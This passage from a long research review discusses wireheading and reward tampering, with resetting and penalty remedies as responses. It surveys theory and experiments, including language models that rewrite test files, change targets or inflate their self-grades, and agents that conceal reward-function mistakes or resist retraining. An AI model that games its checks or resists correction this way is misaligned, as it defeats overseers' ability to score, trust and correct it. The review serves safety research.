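A compromise would be to penalise the agent only for making a change more likely. Editing the function, or hiring someone to edit it, would raise the probability of a change from near 0 to near 1 and bring a penalty of about 900. The agent would receive no penalty for a correction that the designers made on their own initiative, so it would gain nothing by blocking one. But suppose the agent notices a mistake in its reward function, and reporting it would raise the chance of a correction from 10% to 90%. The penalty for reporting would be 720, so the agent would keep quiet. Designers could exempt reports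 from the penalty, but a hedonistic agent could then invent a mistake and report it to get the edit it wanted.

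## Are the remedies needed if an agent judges changes by its present goals?

An agent that judges every change by its present goals has no reason to wirehead by editing its reward function, so it needs neither remedy to stop it from doing so. It can still damage its reward function by mistake, and resetting and revulsion may help with that. Tyler and Omohundro preferred an agent that judges changes this way to one held back by revulsion. Yampolskiy described their view as the consensus among researchers at the time of his survey, although he didn't share it.

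He quotes an illustration by Yudkowsky in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want to kill anyone now and knows the pill would make him more likely to do it.

### Scoring games instead of the counter

Omohundro gives the example of a chess machine that keeps a count of its wins. Before changing itself to add to the counter instead of playing, the machine predicts what would happen if it did. If its model represents chess and winning correctly, it predicts that it would win fewer games. It therefore rejects the change, and Omohundro expects it to work hard to prevent any such change.

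*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) states the argument more precisely, using an "observation-utility maximiser" whose utility function scores the whole history of its actions and observations. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected score under its current function. It could replace that function or falsify its memories, but neither is likely to score well under the current one.

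Dewey thought that this would also deal with input tampering. If the chess agent rewires its sensors and then sees a thousand wins, the rewiring is also part of the history, so a properly designed function would give those wins no credit. Designing that function is hard. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues shows that one exists for any task that some fixed policy can reliably do, because the function can reward the agent only while it follows that policy. In one of the paper's grids, where the agent can stick fake diamonds on its camera lens, such a function would reward one step up, one step to the right and then standing still. But anyone who knew enough to write this function could program those steps directly.

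Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a more practical version. His agent first learns a model of the world from its actions and observations, then scores the world as the model represents it. He compares this to judging that his dogs are reasonably happy when he can't see them but believes they are resting in the kitchen. A film changes what he sees, but it doesn't change his model of the real world because he knows it is make-believe.

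In Hibbard's first example, the world has three true-or-false variables. They follow fixed rules, except that one takes the wrong value 1% of the time. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever its own signal matches the third. It can also flip a switch that replaces what it sees with anything it likes. Hibbard proves that the agent leaves the switch off, because it needs real observations to work out the third variable. Under his rules, an agent that kept watching could always match the third variable, while one that left the switch on would be right 99% of the time at first but only about 66% after a hundred steps.

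This protection comes from the agent's need for information. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would place no extra value on observing. It would then have no reason either to keep the switch off or to turn it on. He also acknowledges that his examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents.

Stating the goal is difficult too, because designers have to describe it before the agent has learned its model. If the goal is that John Smith is healthy, the agent must find something in its model that matches "John Smith" and his health, and it may fail. Everitt and colleagues add that retraining can change how a model stores its beliefs. Before retraining, a model might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and afterwards it might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function based on those numbers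 would encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresaw this might try to prevent the retraining.

### Agents that do and don't foresee the change

Hibbard also argued that his agents wouldn't choose to modify their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that his result shows only that at least one optimal policy makes no modifications, which is true even of ignorant agents. Their proof for realistic agents is stronger because it shows that every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications.

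Their 2019 paper calls the general principle *current-reward-function optimisation* and traces it to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is useful. Realistic and ignorant agents both follow this principle, because they score all future states with their current reward function.

If something changes the function anyway, such an agent starts to work against its earlier goals. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, once the function rewards diamonds, push them out again.

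A realistic agent foresees that changing its reward function would change its later actions, so it treats its later self as a separate agent that may have different goals. It preserves the reward function so that its later self will cooperate. An ignorant agent plans as if its present reward function will determine all its later actions, so it has no reason to protect or change that function.

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues treated the ignorant agent's lack of foresight as a fault, but by 2019 they also saw it as a design choice. They recommend the agent with foresight if protecting the reward function from accidents matters more, and the one without foresight if letting users change the function matters more.

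They also describe an agent that learns about the reward function its designers intended. It treats corrections as evidence, so in the grid it goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's update is trustworthy. But its designers have to tell it in advance how people's feedback relates to what they want, and it may seek that feedback in unwelcome ways, such as forceful interrogation.

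### When the present goal favours a change

Omohundro names three exceptions to his claim that systems will preserve their utility functions. All three arise because a utility function is physically stored somewhere in the world.

- A function could refer to itself. If it values the time during which the stored function equals zero, the best way to satisfy it is to set the stored function to zero.
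- A function could take up a lot of memory, so the system might delete parts that it doesn't expect to use.
- Other agents could read the function, so the system might add a desire to retaliate as a deterrent.

The 2019 analysis by Everitt and colleagues excludes these three cases by assumption. It assumes that rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the future reward function, which excludes the first case, and that the reward function doesn't directly affect the world, which excludes the other two. It also assumes that the function carries no information about what will happen next. Without that assumption, an agent might edit its function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

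Omohundro calls the first two exceptions unlikely, and none of the exceptions is wireheading in the usual sense. The second could still do harm if the system deleted a part it later needed. A reset would restore that part but also use up the memory the system had saved.

Even in ordinary cases, an agent can judge changes correctly by its present goals and still make ones that are bad for its designers. Designers often make a learner try random actions so that it doesn't settle too early on a wrong picture of the world. The agent usually estimates that these actions will reduce its reward, so Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Similarly, if designers want an agent's utility function to change as it learns more about their wishes, the agent will have an incentive to freeze the function. A revulsion against such changes could help, but only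 if the penalty exceeded the agent's expected gain.

Tyler's condition, that the goal must describe the world and not a stand-in for it, is harder to meet. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that gets reward when its satellite receiver places it at the destination. The car finds a bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. It hasn't changed its reward function, and the trick earns reward under that function. An agent that judges changes by its present goals will preserve a goal even if it is badly stated, and neither resetting the reward function nor building in revulsion would correct that goal.

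### Is 99% accuracy enough?

Omohundro assumes that an AI will take the actions that it believes are most likely to meet its goals. Yampolskiy objects that those beliefs will sometimes be wrong. Gandhi in the example knows what the pill does, but someone who finds a pill in real life doesn't, and can't analyse it perfectly. If an agent predicts the results of editing its reward function with 99% accuracy, then on average one in a hundred of its decisions about such edits will be wrong. Since a superintelligent machine will make trillions of decisions per second, Yampolskiy concludes that it "will go astray as soon as it is turned on".

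The arithmetic is right if the edits are independent. If each has a 99% chance of coming out right, the chance that 100 all do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the chance of at least one error passes one half at the 69th edit. But the arithmetic applies only to decisions about the reward function, and choosing a chess move isn't one. A machine that makes trillions of decisions per second but considers one edit a day has about an even chance of getting through 69 days without an error.

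Wrongly rejecting a good edit also does no lasting harm. Suppose that one in ten of the edits the agent considers is harmful and that it misjudges 1% of them. It then accepts one harmful edit for every thousand it considers, and has about a 90% chance of considering 100 edits without accepting a harmful one. It could also check each edit more than once. Three independent checks would all miss a harmful edit only one time in a million, although checks by the same agent are likely to share blind spots. The agent can also reject any edit it doesn't understand, just as people can leave an unknown pill alone.

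These replies depend on the agent recognising an edit. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, note that an agent may also change itself indirectly, by influencing its operator or exploiting bugs. For an agent that is physically part of its world, it isn't clear what counts as self-modification. One edit a day could therefore be a serious underestimate.

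Yampolskiy also assumes that an error is permanent. A realistic agent won't repair the error by itself, but a reset would undo a mistaken edit just as it undoes an accidental fault. The 99% argument is therefore one of the better arguments for resetting, a remedy that Yampolskiy rejects in the same survey.

He also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might decide that its real aim was to satisfy whatever goal it had, and switch to an easier one. It would then be a hedonistic agent. But a realistic chess agent adds up wins by its present standard, and that calculation doesn't reward it for being satisfied. The objection is more worrying when designers believe their agent is realistic but aren't sure.

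### Small errors that grow

Tětek and colleagues tested the effect of imperfect judgement mathematically. They extended the 2016 model to agents whose choices are always nearly optimal, meaning that their expected discounted total never falls more than a small amount ε below the best possible. Without self-modification, the loss stays within ε. With self-modification, the possible loss after t steps grows to

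ε/γᵗ⁻¹

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything the agent could still have earned.

Discounting is the cause. Take an agent with γ = 0.9 and a margin of error ε = 0.01 that can earn at most 10 in total. It values a reward 66 steps from now at less than a thousandth of the same reward today. If it modifies itself so that it earns nothing from that point on, it loses 10 as valued then but less than 0.01 as valued now, which is within its margin of error. With γ = 0.99, the same thing takes 917 steps.

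The loss doesn't grow over time if the agent reasons perfectly from slightly wrong information. If its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 per step, it loses at most 0.2 out of 10 when γ = 0.9. Wrong beliefs about the world can cause larger losses. If its predictions are off by 1% at each step, it loses at most 1.65 out of 10 when γ = 0.9, but the limit is 99.5 out of 100 when γ = 0.99, which guarantees very little for a patient agent.

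An agent might misjudge an edit because it has the facts wrong or because it reasons badly from the right facts. Yampolskiy's 1% could be either kind of error, but only the second can produce the exponential loss. Tětek and colleagues stress that they analyse the worst case and that not every such agent would do this badly.

The results of Tětek and colleagues weaken one of the main arguments against revulsion. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues argued that punishing self-modification is unnecessary because realistic agents make only safe changes. That proof assumes that agents choose perfectly. Tětek and colleagues drop the assumption, but they leave out punishments for self-modification and any way for people to correct the agent, so they test neither remedy.

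A simple calculation suggests that a small penalty would help. In the model, an edit never lets an agent do better than the best policy without edits. If the penalty for each edit is slightly more than ε, any edit leaves the agent more than ε short of the best total, so an agent whose every choice is within ε of the best will never make one. With ε = 0.01, a penalty of 0.02 is enough, whereas the hedonistic agent in the earlier example needed one of more than 890. More generally, the penalty has to be larger than the amount by which a realistic agent might overrate an edit.

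### What each remedy does for each agent

The table below is an inference from the arguments so far and doesn't come from the literature. It adds the plain trial-and-error learner to the three planning agents.

| Agent | Resetting | Revulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Undoes faults and mistaken edits | Stops edits that the agent overrates by less than the penalty |
| Hedonistic | Limits the gain from each edit, but gives the agent a reason to disable the clock | Raises the cost of each edit, but gives the agent a reason to find another route |
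| Ignorant | Undoes accidental edits without resistance | Breaks the tie against edits that the agent recognises |
| Trial-and-error learner | Limits how much it learns from an edit | Can keep it from ever experiencing the reward |

For a realistic agent, which judges changes by its present goals, both remedies mainly guard against mistakes. For a hedonistic agent, they make wireheading less rewarding without removing the motive for it, so they work only while every way around them would lose the agent more reward than it gained. They may help most with ignorant agents and simple learners, which can stumble into wireheading but don't plan ways around a safeguard.

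The entries for resetting assume that the agent can't reach the clean copy or the clock, and that the original function is worth restoring. The system must also restore the learner's stored values. The entries for revulsion assume that a detector recognises edits and that the penalty still applies when the agent comes across an edit. None of the entries covers input tampering.

The table also assumes that designers know which kind of agent they have, and they may not be able to tell from the name of the algorithm. Everitt and colleagues (2019) suggest that some variants of Sarsa may naturally take changes to their reward function into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them. Yet a Q-learner that has discovered a rewarding edit will keep making it, much as a hedonistic agent would. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes reinforcement learners, which may wirehead,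 from future systems that value states of the world. It suggests that the learners may never become superintelligent because they don't model themselves. That may be true of a plain trial-and-error learner, but an agent can plan with a detailed model of itself and still be hedonistic. Designers who mistook such an agent for a realistic one might set a penalty of 0.02 when they needed 890.

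## What have experiments shown about pricing self-stimulation?

In the most direct experiment so far, a small penalty for each act of self-stimulation was enough to make simple learning agents do their task. With a penalty of 0.1 per act, agents learned the task in all 20 runs, but with 0.01 they learned it in only 3. The experiment comes from *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a single-author preprint by Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University. It tests a basic form of revulsion on trial-and-error learners, so it is weaker evidence about agents that can plan a way around a penalty.

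### An agent with three needs

Metoyer trained agents on two small puzzle games. In DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent gets a reward of up to 1 for finishing, depending on its speed, and nothing if it runs out of steps.

An agent that starts by acting at random seldom finishes such a game, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. Metoyer's version is loosely modelled on drives such as hunger. The agent has three needs, for exploring, grasping and opening, each measured from 0 to 1. Each need starts every episode (one attempt at the game) at 0.5 and grows at every step, by 1/160 in the slower setting and 1/40 in the faster one. Seeing a new view lowers the exploring need by 0.1. In DoorKey, picking up an object lowers the grasping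 need to 0, and opening or closing a door does the same for the opening need.

The paper adds up the squares of the needs and calls the result the agent's drive:

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

At each step, the agent's extra reward is the amount by which D has fallen. Bringing one need from 0.5 to 0 gives a reward of about 0.25. If nothing relieves the needs, D rises and the reward is negative. At the slower growth rate, the reward for the first idle step of an episode is about -0.019.

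The agent loses as much reward when D rises as it gains when D falls by the same amount, so the rewards over an episode add up to the starting D minus the final D. D starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't fall below 0, so the agent can't get a total of more than 0.75 from relieving needs, whatever it does. Metoyer proves that this limit also holds when the agent discounts later rewards.

The games have seven actions, one of which normally does nothing. In some runs, Metoyer turned this action into a button that sets all three needs to 0. Pressing it at the start of an episode gives the agent the full reward of 0.75 without any progress in the game. Metoyer calls this resetting the needs, but it is tampering by the agent, not a safeguard that restores the reward function. The button is a form of input tampering because it changes only the needs that the reward function takes as input.

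An agent that neglects the game for the button gets less reward than it could. If it never finishes, it can earn at most 0.75 per episode. Metoyer worked out routes to the finish in 200 layouts of each game. At the slower growth, the best routes with one or two presses earned at least 1.48 in DoorKey and 1.56 in KeyCorridor, so an ideal planner would press once or twice and then finish the game.

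### What the button did to learning

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard trial-and-error method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Each run lasted two million steps. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its attempts near the end of training. "Rescaling" in the table is an optional part of PPO that puts the differences between actual and expected results in each batch of experience on a common scale.

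| Game | Growth of needs | Rescaling | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, Metoyer had predicted that 6 of 20 runs would succeed despite the button, but none did.

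With rescaling on, agents given only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the slower-growing needs raised this to 20, but also adding the button, which let agents relieve those needs themselves, lowered it to 1.

Unlike Olds's rat at its lever, these agents pressed the button on only 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, while choosing at random among the seven actions would give 14%. Their choices stayed almost as varied as random ones. In DoorKey they picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%. Metoyer therefore says that PPO failed to learn the task and that its rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew, rather than that it learned to tamper.

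Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which would keep its needs low and earn it most of the 0.75 before it has learned anything. Relief also comes often and immediately, while the agent rarely finishes the game, so the frequent signal may keep it from learning from the rare one.

The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the button reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task. The button seems to have kept the other 70 from ever starting to learn it, which is a reason to have any aversion in place from the start of training.

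### Four prices for a press

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed amount from the agent's task reward for each press. These runs used DoorKey with the slower growth and rescaling turned on.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Runs averaging at least one press per episode | Average success over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 20 | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 19 | 15% |
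| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 7 | 60% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0 | 82% |
| No working button | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | – | 90% |

The result with a penalty of 0.1 contradicted Metoyer's prediction that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed and the rest would keep tampering. The agents did learn more slowly than they would have without a working button, and 7 of the 20 still pressed it at least once per episode. A penalty of 1 stopped the pressing and removed most of the delay in learning.

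At this growth rate, an ideal planner in the small grid mentioned earlier, which had only two of the three needs, stops pressing once the price exceeds 0.0114. The threshold is probably also low because picking up the key and opening the door relieve the same needs a few steps later, so pressing mainly makes the relief come sooner.

By that measure, a penalty of 0.01 is slightly too low to stop even an ideal planner from pressing, and 0.1 is nearly nine times what is needed. The real margin in the full game was probably smaller, because the first press there relieves three needs instead of two. Metoyer's figures for the 200 DoorKey layouts allow a rough check. In the worst layout, the shortest route without a press earns 1.419. Pressing once and then taking the shortest route earns at least 1.477 in every layout, so the press is worth at least 0.058 in the worst one. A planner choosing between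 those two routes would press at any penalty below 0.058, and 0.1 is less than twice that.

The ideal planner and the learners differ most when the price is a fraction of a point too low. At a price of 0.01, the planner presses once and then finishes the game. The learners pressed about once every 23 steps and mostly never learned to finish.

Immediate profit may explain part of this. After a press, the needs grow back from 0. If nothing else relieves them, another press yields more than 0.01 after 10 steps but doesn't yield more than 0.1 until after 30. At a price of 0.1, the typical episode at the end of training lasted 35 steps, so a second press had little time to become profitable. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the first press still brought an immediate profit of 0.65 and most of the agents gave that up too. Metoyer tested no price between 0.01 and 0.1, so it is unclear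 where the change happens or how sudden it is.

### How closely does this resemble the two remedies?

Pricing self-stimulation means attaching a standing penalty to it, which is the simplest form of revulsion. The penalty was tiny compared with the 890 calculated earlier for a hedonistic agent, because the reward from tampering had a cap.

The agents in these games couldn't use any of the ways around a revulsion. The button was the only way to tamper with the needs, no other program could press it for the agent, and the agent couldn't switch off the penalty. The agents also faced the penalty from their first step, so none of them had already formed a habit of pressing the button. The results support using a penalty on a trial-and-error learner whose designers know every way it could tamper. They don't resolve Tyler's objection about third parties.

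Even in these games, a price on the button would not have applied to every shortcut. In some runs without the button, agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because picking it up relieved the grasping need. With rescaling on, none of the 20 DoorKey agents ended up doing this at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. Metoyer tested prices only at 1/160, where the problem didn't arise.

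The button loosely resembles a temporary edit to the reward function. Its effect fades as the needs grow back, and the agent can press it again, much as Yampolskiy imagined an agent making one temporary edit after another. But pressing the button many times in an episode earns hardly more reward than pressing it once or twice, while an agent that repeats an edit to its reward function gets extra reward each time. Also, nothing undid the tampering to protect the task. Each new episode reset the needs to 0.5, but that only let the agent collect relief again.

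### How reliable is the study?

Metoyer reports every registered prediction, including the 9 of 23 that were not supported, and has published the code and data. The differences in the main results, such as 1 run in 20 against 20 in 20, are also too large to attribute to chance.

The registration is hard to verify. From the third of five rounds onwards, Metoyer recorded a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) for each file of predictions. Readers can check the published file against the hash, but they have only Metoyer's word for when the file was written. The calculations showing that finishing the game beats neglecting it were done after all the experiments, so the explanation that the failure was a fault of learning came after the fact. All the runs used one learning method with nearly the same settings, and the price tests used only one game.

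Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, repeated the tampering test with a different reward and a publicly timestamped protocol. A computer search chose the reward by trying different strengths and growth rates for four needs and favouring the combinations that helped agents learn two games. The agents had no button during the search. Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the chosen reward, 20 with a free button and 20 without. Average success over training was 83% without the button and 14% with it. In the protocol, Metoyer had predicted a collapse because the first press would give a reward of about 0.64.

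This result strengthens the evidence that an easily triggered reward can stop PPO from learning, although it comes from the same author and uses the same learner. It also fits Tomasik's remark that evolution will favour resistance to a drug if the drug is common enough. The button was absent during the search, so there was no selection for rewards that resist it.

### Other experiments on small agents

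Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to determine when an agent becomes addicted. They adapted Snake, a video game in which a snake grows by eating seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gives k times the reward of a seed but lengthens the snake by u squares instead of one, which makes the rest of the game harder. They call the agent addicted if it prefers the drug even though eating it leads to a worse position.

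They derived two conditions. The drug must make the snake grow by more squares than the number of seeds it is worth, so k must be less than u. Its extra immediate reward must also outweigh anything the snake could still earn from seeds, which they guarantee by requiring

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

Here n is the width of the board and L₀ is the snake's starting length. The board was 8 squares wide, the snake started at length 4, and γ was 0.9, so k would have to exceed 55. This means the drug would have to lengthen the snake by more than 55 squares on a board with only 60 free. The condition is meant to be sufficient, not necessary, but it has little practical use on a board this small.

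Behzadan and colleagues trained some Q-learners with a drug that had no effect, some with a drug where k = 1.5 and u = 4, and some with a drug where k = 6 and u = 8. They write that the last pair of values satisfies both conditions, but it makes the left side of the inequality only 5.6, when it must be more than 60. The agents with an active drug scored lower than the others. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but not significantly more. The experiment shows that a tempting side reward can spoil learning, but it doesn't confirm the formula.

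Whether this is wireheading is also debatable. An agent that meets the study's definition expects more total reward from eating the drug than from avoiding it, even after allowing for the worse position the drug leaves it in. It is correctly following a bad reward function. The study did not test a penalty or any other remedy.

Unlike Metoyer's agents, the planning agent in the *AIXIjs* demonstration could predict the reward from tampering before it had ever tampered. It searched a maze for a source of reward until the tile that falsifies its senses came within its planning range of six steps, then went straight to that tile. After that, every action brought the maximum reward, so the agent had no incentive to keep searching.

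*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tests a practical way for an agent to judge changes to itself by its present goals. When the agent has a surprising experience, it trains one copy of itself with the experience and another without it, then predicts how each would behave. It scores both by its present estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would give the lower score. The method neither penalizes tampering nor restores the reward function.

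In one of their games, the shortest path to the goal crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. An ordinary learner crossed the square when the supervisor was absent. The new agent had first practised in a version where the supervisor was always present, so it had learned to expect the penalty every time. When it later crossed the square unpunished, it discarded the experience because learning from it would have led to more crossings, and so it kept its trained aversion to the square.

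In another game, a version of the grid with rocks and diamonds, a switch makes the agent receive 10 points for a rock instead of losing 1 point. The ordinary learner again pursued the tampered reward, while the new agent kept preferring diamonds. Across all seven test environments, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. But the method needs some early experience without tampering, and Opryshko and colleagues had to build safe versions of the grid games to provide that experience. Designers who don't know what the tampering will look like may not be able to build such versions.

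### The missing test of a reset

In that method, the game restarts whenever the agent discards an experience. A restart would normally put the switch back, so this is the closest these experiments come to a protective reset. However, the restart is meant to keep the agent's predictions accurate, and the main results don't separate its effect from that of discarding the experience.

No published experiment seems to restore an edited reward function after a fixed time and measure whether the agent keeps editing it. Such a test would need little computing, since Metoyer's main experiments took less than 13 hours on one personal computer. Researchers could use the rocks and diamonds, return the switch to its original position after a set number of steps, and vary both that number and the distance to the switch. The earlier break-even formula predicts when repeatedly flipping the switch would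 stop being worthwhile. Metoyer's results suggest that a learner might continue well past that point, because the agents with a free button neglected their task even though finishing it would have earned them more reward.

### A drug that makes drinking unpleasant

Disulfiram, a drug for alcohol dependence, is a human analogy for revulsion. It blocks an enzyme the body needs to break down alcohol, so someone who drinks while taking it usually gets a racing heart, flushing, nausea and vomiting. In *Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence*, Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues (2014) combined 22 randomised trials covering 2,414 patients and measured the benefit in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

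| Trials | Effect of disulfiram | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 0.01 | −0.29 to 0.32 |
| Open-label | 0.70 | 0.46 to 0.93 |
| Open-label, supervised | 0.82 | 0.59 to 1.05 |
| Open-label, unsupervised | 0.26 | −0.02 to 0.53 |

In open-label trials, patients knew whether they were taking disulfiram. In blinded trials they didn't, so patients on a dummy pill had the same reason to fear a drink as those on the real drug. Skinner and colleagues had predicted that blinding would hide any benefit, because they think the drug works mainly through the threat of illness. On their account, patients avoid drinking because they expect it to make them ill, much as a planning agent avoids a penalty it has never incurred. Metoyer's agents, by contrast, had to incur the penalty to learn about it.

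The blinded result could also mean that the drug did nothing and the open-label benefit came from patients' and doctors' hopes. Most of the trials were also weak. Six met none of the six quality criteria, and 11 met only two.

The difference between supervised and unsupervised patients is more relevant to revulsion. A patient can escape the penalty by not taking disulfiram, just as an agent might disable the detector before it tampers. In the largest trial, which was unsupervised, only 20% of the 577 men who completed it took their medication as directed, and disulfiram did no better than the alternatives. Supervision usually means a relative or staff member watches the patient take each dose. The company and encouragement may themselves help, but in eight of ten trials that supervised both groups, the patients on disulfiram did better.

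The analogy with disulfiram is weakest on motive. Many people who take the drug want to stop drinking and accept the threat of illness to help them keep to that decision. A realistic agent might accept a penalty for the same reason, whereas a hedonistic agent would look for a way to avoid it.

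## Do the two ideas apply to language models trained by reinforcement?

The two ideas apply mostly by analogy, because a language model usually has no reward function while people are using it. During training, the model writes answers, a separate program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers then release the weights without the scoring program, so the model has no reward function to edit and a timer would have nothing to restore. During training, though, both remedies have rough counterparts.

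The scoring program is usually a *reward model* or a set of tests. A reward model, used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. Tests can score tasks with checkable results, such as programming. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score without doing the task. Wireheading requires some control over the scoring itself, such as write access to the tests, so much reward hacking isn't wireheading. For example, a model that flatters its users because the reward model overrates flattery hasn't changed how answers are scored.

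### Models that can rewrite the test

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models that access. The model has to use arithmetic to combine a list of numbers into a target. One file holds the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another holds the test. The model can change both files. A hidden check, which plays no part in training, records whether the model solved the original problem.

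Altering the test so that it passes any answer is an edit to the reward function, almost identical to the chess agent's "return 1" command. Changing the target to a number that the model can reach is input tampering. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 cheated on 96.3% of problems, always by altering the test file. A 3-billion-parameter version cheated on 60.7%, always by changing the target.

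The larger model had first learned from about 15,600 worked examples by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. Without those examples, it learned to do the arithmetic instead, as did five of the seven other models in the comparison. This fits the argument for keeping a learner away from its first experience of wireheading, although this model got that experience from another model's examples.

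The environment also contains an accidental reset. Each problem comes with fresh files, so a rewritten test affects the score for only one attempt. The larger model rewrote the test again on almost every problem. Yampolskiy's objection predicts this, since the edit takes a few lines and lasts long enough to earn the full reward. However, Khalifa and colleagues didn't intend the fresh files as a safeguard or compare them with lasting edits, so the result illustrates the objection but doesn't test it.

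OpenAI's o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, though nobody had asked it to. Khalifa and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which another OpenAI model, o3-mini, learned to rewrite grading scripts. *Satisfied, Not Solving* describes a similar 2024 finding by Denison and colleagues that language models trained in environments they could game may go on to tamper with their own reward. In all these cases, the model already had access to the scorer.

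### Models that grade themselves

A model has even more control if the grade it gives its own work is the reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting had two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answer questions and then grade their answers from 0 to 1. In one version of the experiment, this grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but an outside check set the reward.

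Results were worst for summarising news articles in one sentence. When its own grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B soon gave itself about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside and the model didn't grade itself. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. Tampering with the reward didn't always stop a model from doing the task. Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic and still got 75% of the answers right.

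In the summarising task, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 even when they didn't, so more than half of the gap may be ordinary overconfidence. "Accuracy" also measured overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary could score low. The 0.37 difference between the two versions is better evidence of wireheading, because both used the same self-grading prompt.

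Neither remedy helps much with a language model that grades its own answers. The model generates a new grade for each answer, so there is no original reward function to restore. Penalizing inflated grades would require an outside grade to compare them with, and that grade could be used as the reward instead.

### Replacing an exploited reward model

In RLHF, the closest thing to a reset is retraining the reward model after the language model has learned to exploit it. The parallel is loose because the language model never edited the reward model, and developers install a new reward model rather than restore the original, which would still have the errors that the language model exploited.

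Those errors arise because the reward model learns from answers that the language model wrote before training. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and the scores become less reliable. Further training can then raise the score while making the answers worse, which researchers call *over-optimisation*.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how four rounds of retraining affect this problem. In each round, the language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. A large reward model, standing in for human judges, chose the better answer in each pair. A much smaller reward model learned from these choices, and the language model then trained against the small one for 6,000 steps. The large model's scores showed whether the answers had really improved.

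In the first round, the large model's scores collapsed and turned negative once the language model had drifted about 200 nats from its starting point (a nat is a unit for how far one set of probabilities is from another). By the fourth round, the scores stayed positive at such distances. Training the reward model on the choices from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, and averaging several reward models added little benefit at the smallest size. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four under all settings.

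Replacing the reward model therefore helps a good deal but does not eliminate the problem. The experiment used small models and simulated judges, so we can infer little from it about how many rounds a large commercial model would need.

### Going back to an earlier model

A new reward model doesn't remove the habits that the language model picked up from the old one, just as a reset didn't stop the trial-and-error learner from pressing its button. Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to begin each round:

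- **Restarting from the original model** was the most robust.
- **Continuing from the latest model** failed. It over-optimised again in the second round, and its average score by the large reward model never rose above zero in the third and fourth.
- **Blending the weights** from the start and end of the previous round gave steady improvement, but it didn't catch up with restarting and couldn't rescue the worst runs.

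Like any reset of learned values, restarting also discards useful learning.

RLHF normally includes a gentler pull towards the earlier model. The training reward for an answer is

score − β × log(probability now / probability before training)

so the language model loses reward for answers that it has become much more likely to give. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001. At that strength, a model that has drifted 200 nats loses only 0.02 per answer on average, which evidently did not stop it from drifting.

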